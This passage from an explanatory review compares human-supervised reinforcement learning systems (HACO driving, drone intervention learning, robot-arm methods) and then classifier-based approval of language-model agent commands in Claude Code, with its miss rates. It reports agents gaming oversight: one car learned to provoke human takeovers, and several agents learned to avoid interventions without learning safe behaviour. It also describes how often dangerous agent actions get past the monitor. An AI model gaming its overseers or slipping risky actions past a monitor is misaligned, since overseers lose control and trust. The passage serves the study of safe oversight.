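OHP-RL had a clear advantage over the other methods only at pushing the ball. All the methods did worse at pushing the ball and moving the sandbag than at pressing the bell, so high success rates on simple tasks are weak evidence of success on harder ones.

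### Thirty accidents with a person at the wheel

For driving, researchers have counted accidents during training, but in simulators. In *HACO*, the system that Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, presented, a person sat at a steering wheel and took over when a simulated car was about to get into danger. The car learned without a reward, from the person's actions and from a cost for causing a takeover:

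cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's action)

Each action combines steering with acceleration or braking. The cost of a takeover ranges from 0, if the agent and the person would have done the same thing, to 2, if they would have done opposite things. Only the first step of a takeover has a cost. When the researchers removed this cost, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road, because it had learned to make the person take over.

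Training with HACO took about 50 minutes, and the person steered for 27 per cent of the steps. The finished agent reached its destination in 83 per cent of test drives on new roads, compared with 98 per cent for a human. The best ordinary reinforcement-learning method had a similar success rate but caused about 2,760 safety violations in training, while HACO caused 30.

This is a reduction of almost 99 per cent, and good evidence that a human overseer makes training much safer. But there was still about one collision every 100 seconds, even with a person at the wheel whose job was to prevent them. The collisions harmed nobody because they happened in a simulator.

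Peng and colleagues also compared PVP4Real with HACO in simulated driving, using a trained program in place of a real person. PVP4Real completed more drives and needed less intervention. AGSA, the newer driving system that let students hand over most of the monitoring, had a safety cost of 51 in training, so real people have not brought that figure close to zero there either.

The next table compares human effort, accidents and success for systems that real people supervised.

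| System | Human effort | Accidents in training | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, simulated car | 50 minutes, steering for 27% of steps | 30 | 83% |
| PVP4Real, two mobile robots | About 7 minutes per task | No count | 80–100% |
| SiLRI, two types of robot arm | 20 demonstrations, then 40–65 minutes of training per task | No count | 67–100% in four tasks |
| OHP-RL, robot arm | Demonstrations, then corrections | No count | 68–100% |

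The experiments with physical robots mostly measured success, speed and human effort. Without a count of accidents, readers can't tell whether the overseers prevented every dangerous action or the robots were simply too small and slow to do much damage.

### Takeovers teach more than verdicts

All the systems in the table learn from takeovers, which are demonstrations given during training. Many of the systems for robot arms also need demonstrations before training starts. *ReF-HIL* (2026), one of the newest, begins each task with 20 successful demonstrations. The results in the table therefore don't show that an agent can learn from an overseer who can only say "unsafe".

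A drone experiment separated information about when the expert took over from information about what the expert did. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to fly between obstacles while a program acting as the expert took over whenever it predicted a collision. One version received a penalty for every step under the expert's control but learned nothing from the expert's movements. Another received the same penalty and also imitated those movements.

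Both versions still earned a reward for flying towards the goal. The table shows how often the drones collided after training, with no expert to intervene.

| Training method | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Penalty for interventions only | 42% |
| Penalty and imitation of the expert | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with collisions in training | 22.5% |

The drone that learned only from penalties did worse than one that had crashed repeatedly during training. It had learned to avoid situations in which the expert took over, but not what to do once it was in one. This hardly mattered while the expert was present, and its performance was acceptable. HIRL keeps its blocker permanently, so the 42 per cent figure can't be used to predict how often an agent under HIRL would crash, but it is a reason for caution about removing the blocker later.

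The perfect score is uncertain because it comes from only five rounds of ten test flights, and even 50 independent flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also trained a real drone, with a person holding the remote control. Delays of up to 0.4 seconds between observation and decision made the task harder. The drone came to need much less intervention, but the researchers considered it too dangerous to test without the person.

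HACO also did badly when its agent received less information from each takeover. When each takeover had a constant cost of 1, instead of a cost based on comparing the human's action with the agent's, the car learned to stay where it started and never reached its destination. Li and colleagues attribute this to late interventions, which can penalise an action that was already correct. They ran this test only once, and the car had no reward to encourage it to move, so the failure may have more to do with the missing reward than with the reduced information.

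Zhang and colleagues found that with the original form of RLIF, performance on a simulated cabinet task rose at first and then fell rapidly because, as in Lunar Lander, the agent mainly learned to avoid interventions.

Mo and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a version of the sandbag task where the person only moved the robot away from danger and didn't help it towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent, but OHP-RL's fell only from 68 to 52 per cent. A robot with a task reward can therefore learn a good deal from corrections that show little more than where the danger is. However, these corrections still contained a safe movement, and the robot had been given successful demonstrations beforehand.

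The best evidence for using human verdicts without demonstrations still comes from HIRL's video games and MBHI's simulated tasks. The filter that kept a real robot from spilling sweets also learned from hand labels, but it protected policies that had already been trained.

### Approving the commands of language-model agents

Agents based on language models often act by running commands on a computer, and a person can check each command before it runs. In training, developers can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, as *Let It Flow* (2025) does with its ROME agent. When an agent works with a user's real files, a program can do the checking. Anthropic now uses a classifier for this by default in many versions of Claude Code. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, who had refused only 13.6 per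 cent. Like OSGuard's guardrail, however, it works from written instructions and not from one overseer's verdicts.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. An outside test used tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs, with instructions of varying specificity. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions in this test, or 81 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.
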